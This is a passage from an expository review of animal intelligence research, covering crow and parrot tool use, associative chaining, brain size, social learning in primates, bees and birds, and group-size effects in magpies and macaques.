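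New Caledonian crows are shy and hard to follow through forest, so Troscianko and Rutz attached small video cameras to the tails of 19 birds and obtained nearly 12 hours of footage from ten of them. *Activity profiles and hook-tool use of New Caledonian crows* (2015) reports that four of the ten used tools, and that tool-related behaviour took up about 3 per cent of all ten birds' time and 19 per cent of their foraging time. The other six may also have used tools when their cameras were off. The study area had no freshly fallen logs full of larvae that season, so crows may use tools more in other years.

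### The value of a crow's tools

Christian Rutz and colleagues used chemical traces in feathers and blood to estimate how much of the New Caledonian crow's diet depends on tools. According to Science Update, they estimated that wood-boring larvae supply over 40 per cent of the fat and about 15 per cent of the protein. A crow can get few of these larvae with its beak alone. *The Ecological Significance of Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2010) estimates that just a few larvae supply enough energy for a day.

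Hooked tools take longer to make than plain sticks, but crows extract food two to ten times as fast with them, depending on the task. Whether a hook is worth making depends on how often the crow uses it. Let m be the extra time needed to make the hook, t the time to extract one item with a plain stick, and h the time with the hook. The crow recovers the extra time after n items:

n = m / (t − h)

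In the video recordings, one crow took 179 seconds to make a hook and another took 59 seconds. Suppose a plain stick needs no preparation and takes 60 seconds per item. If the hook is twice as fast, the crow that spent 179 seconds making it saves time overall from the sixth item onward. If the hook is ten times as fast, that crow saves time from the fourth.

A crow that loses a hooked tool early wastes much of the effort of making it. In *New Caledonian crows keep ‘valuable’ hooked tools safer than basic non-hooked tools* (2021), Klump, St Clair and colleagues offered wild-caught crows 21 tools, only one of them hooked, and the birds strongly preferred the hooked one. In a second experiment, crows that had made hooked tools were more likely to keep them underfoot or in a hole between uses than crows using plain sticks from the forest floor. The plant material also seemed to affect how the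 crows treated a tool, so the hook may not be the only thing they value.

Faster feeding should help a crow survive and breed, but these experiments did not measure either. The University of St Andrews' *Crows 'hooked' on fast food* (2018) predicts that hook users will live longer and leave more offspring. The technical hypothesis also needs evidence that more intelligent crows gain more from their tools than other crows. If they do not, selection could favour a stronger urge to handle sticks and leave reasoning unchanged.

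### Tool use in captivity

The Hawaiian crow, or ʻalalā, became extinct in the wild in the early 2000s. Rutz, Klump and colleagues (2016), in *Discovery of species-wide tool use in the Hawaiian crow*, tested 104 of the 109 surviving captive birds with a log that had food in its holes and crevices. Of the birds tested, 78 per cent used sticks to reach for the food, including 93 per cent of the adults. Most tool users did so in their first trial, usually within minutes.

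Seven young birds that had never seen a skilled adult also began using objects to poke at hidden food, and five eventually got some. The team then simulated how the skill could have spread among birds that had shared aviaries. One inventor was enough only if every bird could learn from any other. When learning depended on age, which is more realistic, the skill needed eight separate sources. Rutz and colleagues therefore think tool use was part of the species' natural behaviour, although the only hint from the wild is a report of one bird carrying a twig.

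The last common ancestor of Hawaiian and New Caledonian crows lived about 11 million years ago, according to the University of St Andrews' *Tropical crow species is highly skilled tool user*. Tool use therefore probably evolved separately in the two. The Hawaiian crow's closest relative is the rook, which is not known to use tools in the wild, but captive rooks have dropped a large stone into a container to release a small one, then used the small stone to get food. Rooks seem to control sticks less well than the two tool-using crows, so selection may have improved stick handling in species that already shared much of the problem-solving ability.

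Goffin's cockatoos, from Indonesia's Tanimbar Islands, nest in tree holes and do not build with sticks, so an inherited nest-building skill is unlikely to explain their tool use. *Goffin's cockatoos make the same tool type from different materials* describes how a captive male called Figaro began cutting splinters from larch wood to rake in food from behind a grid. In a later experiment by Auersperg, Köck and colleagues (2018), cockatoos adjusted the length of cardboard strips to the distance of the food but did not adjust the width to the size of the opening (*Tool making cockatoos adjust the lengths but not the widths*). According to *Object manufacture based on a memorized template*, the species performs as well as New Caledonian crows in many laboratory tool tasks.

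For years, these skills seemed to exist only in captivity. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reported no sign of tool use in more than 1,800 field recordings. In 2021, Mark O'Hara and colleagues described two wild cockatoos, held temporarily in an aviary on the islands, that made up to three kinds of wooden tool, each with a different function, to extract the seeds of a sea mango. The team also found signs that free-living birds do this, although the habit is not species-wide and the cockatoos don't depend on it. Even extensive fieldwork can therefore miss tool use that only a few animals practise.

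Kea beaks are poorly suited to holding sticks, but *Innovative problem solving in macaws* cites experiments in which kea used sticks to knock food off a pedestal inside a box. There is also some evidence that wild kea use sticks to trigger traps set for stoats. A captive kea named Bruce, who is missing the upper half of his beak, preens with pebbles. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, he picked up pebbles and applied nearly 94 per cent of them to his body, and no other kea in the study preened this way.

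Among the great apes, gorillas and bonobos show a similar mismatch. They rarely use tools to get food in the wild but use them readily in captivity. Field records therefore show where tool use is habitual, but they are a poor guide to which species are capable of it.

### Hidden food, islands and suitable bodies

If many species can use tools, local conditions may determine which of them do. Rutz and colleagues note that New Caledonian crows, Hawaiian crows and the woodpecker finch of the Galápagos all evolved on remote tropical islands. Milius explains in *Hawaiian crows ace tool-user test* that these islands have no true woodpeckers to compete for insects in wood, and few predators to catch a bird with its head in a hole. Some primates fit this pattern too. White-faced capuchins use stone tools on two islands off Panama but are not known to do so regularly on the nearby mainland, and many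 of the stone-using macaques also live on islands. Living on an island may make tool use more likely, but most island birds do not use tools, and chimpanzees and bearded capuchins use them on continents.

Food shortage may also favor tool use. Sabine Tebbich and colleagues found in 2002 that woodpecker finches in the dry lowlands spent about half their foraging time using tools in the dry season, whereas finches in the wet uplands rarely used them. In 2014 Amanda Melin and colleagues reported that white-faced capuchins in Costa Rica extracted hidden insects mostly when fruit was scarce. Melin's team suggested that seasonal shortages selected for dexterity and problem solving. But Noemi Spagnoletti and colleagues found that bearded capuchins in Brazil did not use stone tools more when other food was scarce. Their tool use may depend more on how often they come across nuts and suitable stones.

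Body shape also affects tool use. New Caledonian crows have an unusually straight bill and a wide overlap between their eyes' fields of view, which let them see the tip of a stick held in the bill. Hawaiian crows also have fairly straight bills and highly mobile eyes. *New Caledonian crows attend to multiple functional properties of complex tools* suggests that a curve in the shaft of a hooked tool helps keep its tip in view. These features make tool use easier, but some may have evolved because the birds' ancestors already used tools. Special anatomy is not essential, since kea use tools without a suitable beak and some dolphins carry sponges without hands.

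The extractive foraging hypothesis applies more to animals that open many kinds of food, often only in certain seasons, than to specialists such as anteaters. An anteater does not need intelligence to get at hidden ants, because it reaches them with its long tongue and needs no new solution for each nest. A capuchin that eats fruit, cracks nuts and pulls insects out of branches has to learn several techniques and when to use each.

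### Inherited tendencies and learned chains

Some impressive tool use may result largely from inherited tendencies. Young New Caledonian crows begin practising with sticks about a week after they first wander from the nest, even when people raise them away from adult crows. Miller and colleagues report that in one experiment, birds that watched their human foster parents use tools spent longer handling them, so example also matters. Young ravens handle objects about as much as young New Caledonian crows do, but combine one object with another far less often. Selection may therefore have acted more on what crows are inclined to do with objects than on their ability to reason about them.

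Inherited tendencies do not explain all tool use. Hawaiian crows learn to use tools without performing the stereotyped movements that come before tool use in New Caledonian crows. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* notes that parrots lack the habits thought to prepare corvids for tool use, such as storing food, and most do not weave nests from sticks. Kea and Goffin's cockatoos are therefore better evidence of individual invention than New Caledonian crows.

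A second explanation is associative chaining, in which an animal learns a sequence one link at a time. An object that regularly precedes food becomes rewarding in itself, so the animal will work to obtain it. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, argue that chimpanzees could learn to crack nuts in this way without having the whole sequence in mind. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* develops this idea as a formal model. In simplified notation, when situation S leads to situation S′, the learned value of S changes by:

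Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here w is the learned value of a situation, u is its inborn value and α is the speed of learning. Suppose the taste of a nut has an inborn value of 1, α is 0.5 and all learned values start at zero. The first success raises the learned value of an open nut to 0.5. On the second success, holding a stone leads to the open nut, so the value of holding the stone rises to 0.25. On the third, the value of a nut lying on the anvil rises to 0.125. With each success, value spreads one step further back in the sequence.

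The hard part of learning to use a tool is succeeding for the first time. An animal that can choose among m actions at each of l steps has m^l possible sequences. If r of them work, it needs about m^l / r random attempts to find one. With ten actions and a single correct sequence of five, that is 100,000 attempts. Lind and Jon-And cite field observations in which young chimpanzees took nearly four years to combine the five basic actions of nut cracking. A young chimpanzee that finds a nut already on an anvil has only three actions left (picking up a stone, striking and eating), which reduces the figure to 1,000. An inherited tendency to pick up stones would reduce it further, so both explanations can apply at once.

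Chaining separately learned actions can produce behaviour that looks like insight. The psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a spot and, in separate sessions, to climb on a box and peck at a toy banana. When the researchers placed the box away from the banana, the pigeons pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked at it. Pigeons trained in only some of the steps never solved the problem.

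In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) tested whether chaining could explain how crows use one tool to get another. In the hardest task of the first experiment, a crow had to use a 6 cm stick to get a 10 cm one, use that to get a 20 cm one, and use that to reach the food. Three birds had practised pulling sticks out of tubes with their beaks, and all three used one stick to get another on their first trial. One of them, Betty, solved the three-stick task every time. Three birds without this practice initially got no food in any task that needed more than one stick.

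Chaining would predict this contrast, but practice was not essential. One of the unpractised birds later solved two-stick tasks, and in a second experiment a new bird solved the three-stick task without having practised pulling out sticks. The crows in that experiment were also more likely to go for another stick first when the food was farther away, so they had some sense of when they needed one.

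The birds were worse at choosing which stick to get. In the first experiment's three-stick trials, the first stick that the practised birds tried on the food was the correct one in only two of ten cases. One bird kept extracting sticks even when there was no food. Wimpenny and colleagues found no firm evidence of planning, although they thought the clear tubes might have made the sticks' lengths hard to judge.

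Chimpanzee tool use may involve more than the simplest kind of chaining. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* reports that chimpanzees' stone-tool sequences have a structure that Markov models cannot capture. In the simplest such model, each action depends only on the one before it. However, Lind and Jon-And's animals respond to the current state of the world, which can preserve the effects of much earlier actions. For example, a nut left on an anvil can prompt a blow long after the chimpanzee put it there. The analysis is therefore good evidence of organised behaviour but does not rule out chaining.

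Chaining is compatible with the technical hypothesis. Lineages can differ in how persistently they explore, how quickly they learn and how many situations they can tell apart, and selection for extracting food could improve all three. But chaining makes tool use weaker evidence of planning or causal inference, which are part of the convergent cognitive profile. In 2017, for example, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens, which don't use tools in the wild, chose and kept a tool for later use. Lind replied that an associative model could produce the same choices.

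### Tool use and the growth of the brain

Lefebvre reports that larger brains are linked to more innovation and tool use in both birds and primates, but the link is not strong in either. In birds, relative brain size accounts for 13.4 per cent of the variation in the diversity of technical innovations. In primates, brain size accounts for 13 to 18 per cent of the variation in innovation, tool use and social learning after a correction for shared descent.

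In 2016, Sandra Heldstab and colleagues tested the technical hypothesis more directly by watching 36 primate species handle food and ranking their hand movements by complexity. Simple movements used one hand, while complex ones required the two hands, or separate fingers, to do different things at once. Species with more complex movements had larger brains, did better in cognitive tests and were more likely to use tools or extract hidden food. Diet quality did not affect the relationship, so a richer diet is an unlikely explanation for it.

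The link between skilled handling and brain size is some of the best evidence for the technical hypothesis in primates, but cause and effect could run either way. A larger brain may allow finer control of the hands, which makes more foods available. Heldstab and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which skilled handling and larger brains favour each other, perhaps strengthened by life on the ground, where the hands are freer.

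Comparisons of tool users with their close relatives have given mixed results. Irmgard Teschke and colleagues reasoned in 2013 that, if tool use selects for an understanding of physical problems, tool users should outperform their relatives in physical tasks but not in general learning. New Caledonian crows did have this advantage over carrion crows, but woodpecker finches had none over small tree finches. In 2010 Julia Mehlhorn and colleagues found that brain areas for association and motor learning were relatively larger in New Caledonian crows than in carrion crows, jays and sparrows. Tool use may therefore have changed the brain in the New Caledonian crow's lineage, although crows that already had such a brain might also have been more likely to start using tools.

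Tool use is a poor explanation for the large brains of corvids and parrots as groups. Ravens, rooks, jays and most parrots have large brains for birds but rarely or never use tools in the wild. The simplest reconstruction is that the ancestors of corvids and parrots had large brains before a few species began using tools regularly. *Play behaviour, not tool using, relates to brain mass* also reports that, in a sample of birds, brain mass was related to play but not to tool use. The order is less certain in great apes. All of them can use tools in captivity, so their common ancestor may have used tools and some of its descendants may have stopped.

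Extracting food with the beak or hands is a more plausible cause of convergent intelligence than tool use, because it is much more common in corvids, parrots and primates. Researchers who initially found no tool use in wild Goffin's cockatoos suggested that the birds' technical skill might come from a general ability adapted to opportunistic extractive foraging. Such an ability could explain why an animal can use a stick without needing one in the wild. Testing this requires a measure of how difficult food is to extract. Heldstab's scale of hand movements is a more direct measure than Gibson's four grades of diet, but it would need redesigning for beaks.

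## Social learning and culture in apes, birds and insects

A young animal can often learn from adults how to open nuts, shells and termite mounds instead of working it out for itself. Biologists call a socially learned behaviour a tradition if it lasts in a population. Whiten and van Schaik point out in *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* that many vertebrates and invertebrates learn socially, but lasting traditions seem rarer, and sets of several traditions, which they call cultures, are rarer still. Their cultural intelligence hypothesis is that such learning is a cause of larger brains.

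### How learning from others could pay for a larger brain

By watching a skilled adult, a young animal avoids much of the slow and sometimes dangerous process of trial and error. The same brain then acquires more useful skills, so its energy use is easier to justify. As a simplified illustration, extra brain tissue pays if:

p × v > c

Here p is the chance that a young animal acquires a skill that needs the extra tissue, v is the number of extra offspring it will have because of the skill, and c is the number of offspring it loses by growing and feeding the tissue. If an animal learning alone has a 20 per cent chance of acquiring the skill, v must be more than five times c. If a skilled and tolerant mother raises that chance to 80 per cent, v only has to be more than 1.25 times c.

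A socially learned skill could be cracking nuts or outwitting a rival, so *Social learning and evolution*, by van Schaik and Burkart (2011), presents the cultural intelligence hypothesis as a complement to hypotheses that name a particular benefit. The cultural intelligence hypothesis specifies when animals can obtain such benefits.

Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, distinguish the effects of social learning within a lifetime from its effects over many generations. Within a lifetime, a young animal with more skilled companions learns more skills and gains more experience, which makes it better at solving new problems alone. This requires no genetic change. Over generations, selection should favor better social learning in species whose young regularly have such companions. Because social and individual learning depend on many of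 the same mental processes, individual learning should improve too, and brains should become larger. If animals from a sociable and a less sociable species grow up in identical conditions, only the effects over generations would lead the sociable species to do better.

That prediction depends on animals using the same processes to learn from others and to learn alone. If they copied each other with a separate mechanism, selection could produce excellent copiers that are no better at solving problems alone, as Humphrey suspected of the Gombe chimpanzees. The biochemist Allan Wilson suggested another way social learning could lead to larger brains. A habit that spreads through a population exposes its members to new conditions, which speeds up genetic change and could drive brain growth.

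Herrmann's team used the same name for a narrower claim, that humans have evolved special social skills for cultural life. It predicts a human advantage in social tasks, whereas the general hypothesis also predicts that cultural species will do better on physical problems they face alone. The children's equal scores on the physical tasks fit the narrower claim better, although children that young have had little time to benefit from other people's knowledge.

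### Innovation, tools and social learning across primates

If selection for social learning improves other abilities, species whose members learn a lot from each other should also invent more and use more tools. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, looked for this pattern in more than 4,000 articles spanning 75 years. They counted reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging, and took figures on deception from an earlier collection. Their main analysis covered the 62 species with at least one report in any category.

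The more researchers study a species, the more reports there are of almost everything it does. Reader and colleagues therefore fitted a line relating the number of reports to the number of articles on each species in the *Zoological Record*, an index of zoological publications. A species' score was its distance above or below that line, so a well-studied species got a high score only if it had more reports than the line predicted.

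All five scores rose and fell together, and a single component accounted for 65 per cent of their variation. Social learning correlated with tool use at 0.69, extractive foraging at 0.68, innovation at 0.55 and deception at 0.54. The pattern remained without great apes, and after a correction for shared descent a single component still accounted for 53 per cent. The component also predicted how well primates did in laboratory tests, which is good evidence that the scores reflect ability as well as observers' habits.

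Group size was not significantly linked to either the component or the laboratory results, and its correlation with social learning was only 0.12. Having many companions may matter less than having a few that let a young animal watch them closely, as the cultural hypothesis predicts.

Reader and colleagues conclude that high general intelligence evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Baboons and macaques are close relatives, so Lefebvre puts the number of origins of high innovation rates at three or four. Capuchins are the most distantly related of the four groups, which makes them a fairly strong case of convergence within primates.

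The method of counting may have exaggerated the role of social learning. To avoid artificial correlations, the team removed reports that fitted two categories, such as an innovative use of a tool. But they kept reports that combined social learning with another category, because they reasoned that the inventor and the learner are different animals. A report of one capuchin learning to use a tool from another therefore counts towards both social learning and tool use. This double counting cannot explain the correlation of 0.74 between tool use and extractive foraging, but it may have raised the correlations that matter most to the cultural hypothesis.

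The correction for publications adjusts for how much researchers have studied a species but not for what they were looking for. Researchers study chimpanzees partly to learn about culture, and chimpanzees and orangutans account for 68 per cent of the social learning reports. Reader and colleagues found their cases by looking for words such as "traditional", and the vocabulary has changed over time. Hansen and Fuentes (2026) trace those changes in *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* and call for a primate ethnology that uses methods from both the natural and the social sciences.

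Even an accurate correlation would not show that social learning drove the other abilities. Tool use could have made copying more worthwhile, or better memory could have improved all of these abilities. Shultz and Dunbar later found a similar cluster of abilities, but they took much of their data on social learning, tools and innovation from Reader's team, so the two results are not independent.

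### Lifespan, group life and a correction

Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2017), in *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size*, examined which traits are associated with social learning in primates. They reported that social learning increases with absolute brain size, relative brain size, reproductive lifespan and group size. They later found an error in the body masses they had used to calculate relative brain size, and in a *Correction* (2019) they withdrew three of their main findings, including the link between social learning and relative brain size.

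Their method produces many plausible values for each effect. The table shows the percentage of those values with the opposite sign to the team's prediction, so a lower percentage means stronger support. All the social learning estimates adjust for the number of publications on each species, which was a very strong predictor.

| Link tested | Species | Values with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
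| Relative brain size and social learning | 150 | 12.7% |
| Relative brain size and lifespan | 112 | 17.3% |
| Relative brain size and group size | 151 | 9.5% |
| Lifespan and social learning | 117 | 0.5% |
| Reproductive lifespan and social learning | 92 | 0.2% |
| Group size and social learning | 140 | 4.0% |

The error did not affect the link between absolute brain size and social learning, because absolute brain size does not depend on body mass. But the cultural hypothesis has lost some of its most direct support. When Street and colleagues put lifespan, brain size and body mass into the same model for 111 species, lifespan predicted social learning but brain size did not.

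A long adult life gives an animal more time to use what it has learned and to pass it on. Knowledge gained from others could also help an animal live longer. The correlation between lifespan and social learning fits both explanations and cannot show which is right.

The results for the juvenile period fit the hypothesis less well. Species with larger brains for their bodies spend longer as juveniles, but across 101 species, those with longer juvenile periods had fewer reports of social learning after the team controlled for body mass and research effort. A long juvenile period may therefore give the brain time to grow without leading to more learning from others. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how much each young animal learns, so the finding casts doubt on the hypothesis without refuting it.

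In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulations of the cultural brain model, brain size rose with reliance on social learning among species that learned mainly from others, but fell slightly among the rest. A weak link across all primates is therefore compatible with the model. To test the model properly, researchers would need to know which primates learn mainly from others.

### Orangutans in the wild and in zoos

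Sumatran and Bornean orangutans allow a closer test because their brains are broadly similar in size but their social lives differ. *The effects of sociability on exploratory tendency and innovation repertoires*, a 2017 study of wild orangutans, reports that mothers with young spend about 15 per cent of their time near other orangutans in Borneo and 25 to 45 per cent in Sumatra. The young take more than ten years to learn the full range of feeding skills, largely by peering, or watching another animal closely from a short distance.

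*Orangutan males make increased use of social learning opportunities*, a 2024 paper, compares the orangutan populations at Suaq in Sumatra and Tuanan in Borneo. Peering rates differed between the two populations even after the researchers controlled for food availability. Earlier work at the same sites found that young orangutans at Suaq peer more than those at Tuanan, even after accounting for the time they spend with others. The Suaq orangutans also explore more and have more learned skills.

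These field results are consistent with the effect within a lifetime, but the two populations belong to species that separated at least several hundred thousand years ago, so genes, upbringing or both could be responsible. Wild orangutans also avoid new things and explore much less than orangutans in human care. Because where animals live can make this much difference within a species, comparing a wild Bornean orangutan with a zoo-raised Sumatran one would reveal little about inherited ability.

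In 2025 Elliot Howard-Spink and colleagues used field data to simulate how young orangutans learn what to eat. The simulated animals reliably learned the range of foods that adults eat only if they could learn from others in several ways. This suggests that social learning greatly increases what an orangutan knows, although the result depends on the model's assumptions about how orangutans find food alone. The simulation does not show that social learning makes them better at solving unfamiliar problems.

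To test for an inherited difference, Forss's team studied only orangutans born in zoos and raised by their mothers. They gave 19 Sumatrans and 14 Borneans in nine European zoos up to seven physical tasks each. In one task, an orangutan had to get honey out with a tool. In another, it had to move food out of a tube through the end that avoided a trap. The general hypothesis predicts that the two species will differ on tasks like these, which an animal has to solve without help.

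The Sumatran orangutans' odds of solving a task were nearly seven times the Borneans'. If a Bornean had a 40 per cent chance of success, a comparable Sumatran would have about an 82 per cent chance. The published standard error implies a range of roughly 52 to 95 per cent for the Sumatran, so it is clearer that the Sumatrans did better than how much better they did. The Borneans did not outperform the Sumatrans on any task, but the differences on some tasks were not statistically significant.

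The Sumatrans were slower to taste unfamiliar food and handled objects less roughly. In a task where the colour marking the food changed, they opened fewer lids of the wrong colour. Forss and colleagues suggest that caution and self-control explain much of their success. Selection may therefore have changed how orangutans approach a problem more than how well they reason about it.

The study makes differences in zoo conditions an unlikely explanation, but it cannot fully separate inheritance from learning. Even in a zoo, a Sumatran mother may let her young watch more closely than a Bornean mother does, which would have given them better opportunities to learn before the tests began. Forss and colleagues acknowledge that inborn differences in how tolerant role models are could have this effect. Swapping infants between mothers of the two species would separate a mother's influence from an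 infant's genes, but would be hard to justify ethically.

Brain size could also have contributed. The skull capacity of orangutans in eastern Borneo is about 14 per cent smaller than that of Sumatran orangutans. European zoos do not separate the Bornean subspecies when breeding them, so the researchers could not tell whether any of the Bornean orangutans they studied had eastern ancestry.

Even if the difference is inherited, social life may not have caused it. The two islands also differ in food supply, which affects how often orangutans can gather. Rich food could have made Sumatran orangutans more sociable and, separately, favoured different ways of foraging. Two species provide only one comparison, so running the same test on other pairs of related species would add more than further tests on orangutans. Schwob's team studied one such pair, of macaques, and found no difference, but it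 tested how well they understood people rather than how well they solved physical problems.

### Traditions in birds

Lefebvre found fewer than 100 reports of birds learning feeding behaviour from each other, compared with more than 2,300 reports of feeding innovations. In primates, reports of innovation and social learning are about equally common. The low count in birds is weak evidence that they seldom learn from each other, because a birdwatcher can recognise an unusual feeding technique at once but needs long observation or an experiment to find out where the bird learned it.

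In 1921, people near Southampton in England saw blue tits opening milk bottles on doorsteps to drink the cream. By 1949, observers had reported the habit from hundreds of places in England, Wales and Ireland. Researchers then argued for decades over how much of the spread was due to social learning, since a tit could also discover the cream by itself.

In 2015, Lucy Aplin and colleagues started local traditions in wild great tits. They trained a few birds to open a box by sliding its door in one direction, and trained birds in other populations to slide it the opposite way. The technique spread through each population, and most birds preferred the direction the trained birds had used. Great tits have much smaller brains than crows, so a local tradition does not require a brain as large as a crow's.

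New Caledonian crows may have built on earlier techniques. Besides stick tools, they make wide, narrow and stepped tools from torn pandanus leaves, and these three designs seem to have a single origin. If so, crows have changed a tradition over time. However, a single crow might be able to invent even the most elaborate design on its own.

There is little evidence on whether skilled companions make young crows more intelligent. Miller and colleagues found 47 papers on the development of corvid cognition from the past 20 years, covering 16 species. Of the 33 papers that identified or looked for a pattern, 20 reported that performance improved with age. This improvement could come from growth, individual practice or learning from others. Comparing similar young birds with and without skilled companions would help separate these causes.

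### Bees and chimpanzees with trained demonstrators

Many researchers have argued that only humans can learn from others what they could not discover alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, tested this claim with a puzzle box. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, then push a red tab to turn the lid and reach sugar solution. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward, and the bee had to turn away from visible food to do it.

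Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a demonstrator for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24 days. No bee opened a box, though one pushed a blue tab all the way without going on to the red one. In an earlier study, *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, some bees had solved a one-step box without a demonstrator, so the extra unrewarded step seems to explain why no bee opened these boxes.

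The researchers could train demonstrators only by placing a temporary reward under the blue tab and later removing it. They then let each of 15 untrained bees forage alongside a demonstrator for up to about 13 hours. Five learned to open the box, although they never got a reward for the blue tab. Only two of these five later opened ten or more boxes alone.

All five learners had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in a single movement. The five bees paired with a demonstrator that made two separate pushes all failed. Bridges and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator's technique may matter, but the sample is too small to be sure. If technique made no difference, all five learners would still come from the squeezing group about 8 per cent of the time.

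Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a similar result in chimpanzees in the same year. Two groups totaling 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia had access to a puzzle box for three months without opening it. To get a reward, a chimpanzee had to fetch a ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the technique.

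Both experiments show that a demonstrator makes a difficult sequence much easier to learn. A bee that follows a demonstrator to the blue tab has far fewer useless actions to try before its first success. Neither experiment rules out a bee or chimpanzee finding the solution alone, because one might do so in a larger population or with more time.

The experiments also show only one part of cumulative culture. Human trainers invented the techniques and taught them to the demonstrators, so the animals did not develop the solutions through their own successive improvements. A bumblebee tradition would have trouble lasting in the wild. Most colonies in cool climates die at the end of the season and leave only young queens to found new ones, so few skilled workers survive to teach the next generation.

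Bumblebees have only about a million neurons, so social learning cannot in itself require a large brain. It may not require a special mechanism either. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* attributes the spread of string pulling among bumblebees to ordinary association, and *Bumblebee social learning outcomes correlate with their flower-facing behaviour* says that the same kind of learning can explain many experiments across species. Giurfa (2012) argues in *Social Learning in Insects* that how insects learn socially matters more than how impressive their behaviour looks.

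This supports one assumption of the cultural hypothesis but weakens its simplest form. If animals use the same associative learning whether alone or with others, selection for learning from others could improve learning in general. But an animal can benefit from a demonstrator without evolving a large brain, so a large brain must have some further use, such as storing many skills or applying old ones to new problems. A bee that learns to open one box needs far less memory than an orangutan that learns to find and prepare a wide range of foods.

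How much animals learn from each other is more informative than whether they do. *The Ecology of Social Learning in Animals and its Link with Intelligence* concludes that almost all developing birds and mammals rely on others to acquire skills. If that is right, the presence of social learning cannot explain why apes and crows have larger brains than lemurs and doves. According to the paper, testing the cultural hypothesis directly requires field estimates of how much and what kind of social learning occurs in a broad variety of species.

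## Differences within species and selection experiments

Comparisons across species, like those of group size in primates or climate in birds, show which traits have evolved together, but researchers must infer the cause. Within a single species, they can study possible causes more directly by counting the offspring of fast and slow learners, raising young animals with or without companions, or choosing which animals breed.

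As in the work on orangutans, researchers have to separate the effects of social contact during an animal's life from the effects of selection over generations. The social intelligence hypothesis is about selection, so evidence that social contact improves an animal's development supports the hypothesis only indirectly.

### Magpies in large and small groups

Australian magpies, which are not corvids despite their name, defend territories in groups and often help raise each other's young. In *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness* (2018), Ashton, Ridley and colleagues tested 56 wild adults from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds near Perth, Western Australia. The first of the four tasks was the transparent cylinder. In the second, a bird had to learn whether cheese was under a light blue or a dark blue lid, and it passed once it had chosen correctly in 10 of 12 consecutive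 trials. For the third, a day later, the researchers moved the cheese to the other shade. In the fourth, the bird had to remember which of eight covered wells held food.

Birds from larger groups did better on all four tasks, and group size was the strongest predictor of their scores. Birds that did well on one task also tended to do well on the others, and a single component accounted for 64.6 per cent of the variation in scores. Two weeks later, the birds took versions of the tasks that looked different but worked in the same way. Their results were highly consistent, with repeatability between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

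The team also tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest. Group size made no difference at 100 days, but at 200 and 300 days the young from larger groups did better. This timing suggests that growing up in a larger group improves performance, although the team tested only 15 birds at 200 days and 10 at 300. Inherited differences between groups are an unlikely explanation, because over 82 per cent of chicks have a father from another group.

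In *Smarter through group living?*, Smulders (2018) suggests that the birds in larger groups may simply have been hungrier. They face more competition for food, and magpies may form larger groups where food is harder to find. Young birds would also become hungrier as adults stopped feeding them, which fits the timing. Ashton's team found that body mass, foraging efficiency and speed of approach did not explain the scores, but Smulders replies that these are only indirect signs of hunger. A direct test would have measured how much each bird ate from an unlimited supply. Hunger is a weaker explanation for the cylinder task results, since a hungrier bird should find it harder to hold back from food it can see.

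To find which kinds of social contact matter, Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2025), in *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, spent 765 hours recording who played, fought and called with whom, and gave fledglings the colour task at the same three ages. Group size was related to learning speed only at 300 days, when fledglings in larger groups learned faster. At that age, fledglings that received aggression from a larger share of their group also learned faster, as did those that joined choruses started by a larger share.

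The link with aggression fits the Machiavellian version of the social hypothesis, in which the hard problems that favor intelligence come from dealing with rivals. But the researchers used 16 measures of social contact and tested the birds at three ages, so a few links could have arisen by chance. Frequent attacks could also keep a young bird from food, in which case Smulders's objection would apply again.

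### Macaques and geckos in assigned groups

Researchers can control how many companions captive animals have, whereas nobody has moved wild magpies from small groups to large ones. *Social network size affects neural circuits in macaques* (2011), by Jérôme Sallet and colleagues, reports brain scans of 23 macaques from groups of different sizes. Those from larger groups had more grey matter in part of the temporal lobe and in the front of the prefrontal cortex, and activity in their frontal and temporal cortex was more closely coordinated. Scientific American's *social networks matter* reports that grey matter increased by 3 to 8 per cent for each additional companion, depending on the region.

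The monkeys did not choose their groups, so larger-brained monkeys seeking more company cannot explain the result. But the study was not a fully controlled experiment. According to *A Neural Circuit Covarying with Social Hierarchy in Macaques*, the groups ranged from one to seven animals, and their size depended on the needs of other experiments. The team also compared different monkeys instead of scanning the same ones before and after a move. In their review of within-species research, Ashton and colleagues warn that isolation is very stressful for social animals. Some of the difference could come from the harm of living alone rather than the mental demands of company.

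*Social connections predict brain structure in a multidimensional free-ranging primate society* reports a similar finding in free-ranging macaques, which isolation cannot explain. In monkeys with more grooming partners, the same part of the temporal lobe was larger, as was part of the insula, a region folded beneath the brain's surface. Causation could run in either direction here, since larger regions might help a monkey make friends.

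Neither macaque study shows that monkeys with more grey matter are better at anything. In *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, Kaigaishi and Yamamoto (2024) compared grooming records with test scores in free-ranging Japanese macaques. Monkeys whose grooming partners were themselves well connected did better in the cylinder task. They did no better in the A-not-B task, in physical tasks or in social tasks that involved reading human gestures and gaze, and the number of grooming partners predicted none of the scores. However, the monkeys chose correctly only 56 per cent of the time in the social tasks, where chance is 50 per cent, so these tasks could easily have missed real differences between individuals.

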